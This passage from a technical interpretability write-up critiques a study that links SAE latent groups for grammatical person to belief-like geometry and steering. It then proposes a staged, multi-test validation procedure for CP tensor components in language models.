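| 512_471 | Grammatical person and complexity | Failed | Passed | Did not qualify |
| 512_504 | Role in the sentence | Failed | Passed | Did not qualify |
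| 768_596 | Third, first or second person | Passed | Failed | 0.42 |

Only group 768_596 passed all three kinds of test, and it had the highest steering score. But it was the only group in the table that qualified for steering, and if the 11 steering scores were randomly ordered, it would rank first 9% of the time. Its second-person corner was hard to recognise, with a score of 0.07, and steering worked mainly between first and third person. Its position inside the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most, predicted nothing. The result looks more like a single contrast between "I" and "they" than a set of three probabilities.

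The predictive test also has a weakness, because it compared a position in a triangle, which consists of two numbers, with a single latent. Any useful pair of latents might have predicted just as well. Levinson acknowledges that the strongest predictor, group 512_181, could combine several overlapping distinctions instead of tracking beliefs. The 50 predictions also come from the same text samples, so the study's very small p-values overstate the evidence. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary and calls for datasets in which the correct answer is known.

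### The same sequence for CP components

The order of the tests would suit CP well, with a few changes:

1. Fit CP to a small model with known underlying variables. Choose the settings on one set of sequences and report recovery on another.
2. Fit it to the pretrained model. Keep the components that come back in repeated fits, and put an equal number of components from null tensors through every later step.
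3. Estimate each component's strength in new prompts by least squares. Check whether it predicts the model's next tokens better than one PCA direction or one SAE latent does.
4. Label the components from one set of prompts, and score the labels on another set against shuffled labels.
5. Swap each component's strength between prompts, with the controls for direction, position and unrelated text.

Components that share a vector should go through these steps as a group. The comparison in step 3 then needs as many PCA directions or latents as the group has components.

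Requiring a component to pass several tests greatly reduces false positives. Twenty components at each of 32 layers make 640 candidates. If none were real and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 32 would pass a single test, but on average fewer than 0.1 would pass all of three independent tests. In practice the tests are not fully independent. For example, a component that measures prompt length could predict the next token, get an accurate label and change the output when removed. The null components help show how often this happens, provided their tensors preserve properties such as prompt length.
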